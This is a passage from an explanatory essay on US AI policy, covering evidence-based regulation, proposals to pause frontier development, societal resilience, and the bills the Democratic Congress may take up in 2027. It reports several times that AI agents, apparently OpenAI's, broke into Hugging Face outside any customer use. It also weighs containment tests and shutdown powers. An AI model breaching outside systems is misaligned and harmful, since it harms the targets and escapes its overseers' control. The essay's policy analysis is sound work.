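Bommasani and colleagues favour policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure requirements, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harm after release. They say legislators can also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, just as people could predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. They advise officials to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. This is a useful check on putting a very high probability into the example above.

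SB 53 follows this approach, according to Singer and colleagues. Because companies design their own precautions, the law is less likely to impose a bad one.

However, a report does not stop a disaster, and evidence is useful only if it arrives in time. According to the state, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, so the law failed to produce the intended evidence in its first serious test. Singer and colleagues accept that regulation should not end with SB 53. They also raise the possibility that AI will completely automate AI research. Its abilities could then grow extremely fast, and a yearly summary of incidents would be of little use.

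Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about what happens while governments wait. In their 2025 paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because familiar harms are easier to document than unprecedented ones and AI companies control much of the information that researchers need. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and AI companies could do the same.

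The three researchers list 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study AI's risks, so they agree with Bommasani and colleagues about much of what governments should do first. They disagree with people who would postpone regulation until the science is settled. It seems unfair for a company to keep the relevant records private and then benefit from the resulting lack of proof.

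The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so legislators who delayed after that were neglecting strong evidence, but the evidence for the most severe AI risks is still weak. A low standard of proof also lets bad rules through as easily as good ones. France, for example, required a boiler safety device that turned out to be unreliable. Casper and his colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for rules that are cheap or easy to repeal, and for risks whose damage would be permanent.

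### Slowing development until developers can show control

Another way to narrow the gap between AI's abilities and the evidence about them is to slow the growth of those abilities. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, take the more moderate version of this position. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

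Some people want to halt all frontier AI development. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign for this, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) to Russian roulette.

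The best argument for slowing down is that some evidence takes time to collect, no matter how much a company spends. If a developer kept the same model for two years, auditors could finish studying it before its replacement arrived, and its safety record would remain relevant. A slowdown would also put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model.

A pause costs much more than a reporting rule. Suppose it costs 200 units and removes a 5 per cent chance of disaster for a year. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, the pause prevents an expected 50 units, less than it costs. If the disaster would do 10,000 units, the pause prevents 500. But if foreign developers account for half the risk and keep working, that falls to 250. If they also overtake more careful companies during the pause, it may do more harm than good. This is the main objection to a pause in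 one country, and the reason many supporters of slowing down want an international agreement.

A pause also needs a good condition for ending it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until the government had established a federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Creating an agency would not show that developers could control their systems, so the pause could end with that main question unanswered unless the agency had the power to extend it. Requiring developers to pass a series of independent containment tests first would fit the argument for a pause better, though those tests would have the same weaknesses as today's evaluations.

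### Building resilience and regulating uses

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will probably unfold over decades, as electricity's did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They favour making society more resilient and regulating how people use AI. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved companies, which would concentrate power and could make everyone depend on the same few systems.

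In the example, resilience reduces the 1,000 units of damage rather than the 5 per cent chance. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records will lose less in a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent, so its money is not wasted if forecasts of AI disasters prove wrong. This makes resilience attractive to a government that doesn't know which forecasts to believe.

The Hugging Face breach supports part of this argument, because the target's defences worked when the developer's had failed. Strong defences may be the main protection left against open-weight models that nobody can recall. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend relying on any single safeguard, and they expect some incidents to get past every precaution. Their examples of resilience to such incidents include stronger critical infrastructure and better tools for detecting AI-generated content.

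Resilience has limits, because an engineered pandemic might kill millions of people even if hospitals were stronger. Rules about particular uses would also have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no customer was using those agents. Resilience also moves much of the cost to hospitals, schools and small companies, even though the developers create the risk and earn the profits.

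### What can Congress pass after the November elections?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have several competing proposals. The table draws on Crowell & Moring and on National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

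| Proposal | Leading supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments; allow emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate framework | Maria Cantwell | Set enforceable safety standards; require independent audits before release and incident reports |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Make developers liable when an AI system does something harmful that would be illegal for a person |
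| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu | Require the technical ability to shut systems down; let the government order a shutdown in certain catastrophes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a safety agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws by allowing emergency orders that restrict a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. These orders could therefore apply to agents like those behind the Hugging Face breach, but the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

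Even large majorities may not be enough to pass any of these bills. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and in early December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill.

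They have not settled what should happen to state laws either. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presented this as a uniform national standard. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Losing him could make it harder to win the Republican votes the bill needs. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale considers a broad federal override of state AI laws unlikely, so SB 53 and its successors in New York and Illinois will probably remain in force.

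The administration can keep challenging state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue over them, and another in June called for a voluntary framework with frontier developers. The election does not cancel either order, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains.

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that he expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. He thought the scale of the Republicans' defeat might persuade Trump to sign it. According to National Law Review, however, comprehensive legislation may still not pass unless there is a major AI incident. This more cautious forecast looks more likely for now, because Trump has not dropped his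 opposition and the Democrats have not agreed on a bill. Public opinion could change that. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

Congress can collect evidence sooner than it can pass a law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, National Law Review reports. The companies can decline for now, but from January the committees will be able to issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. A subpoena could obtain the kind of internal records that California says OpenAI has not given the state, but it cannot make a company fix a model.
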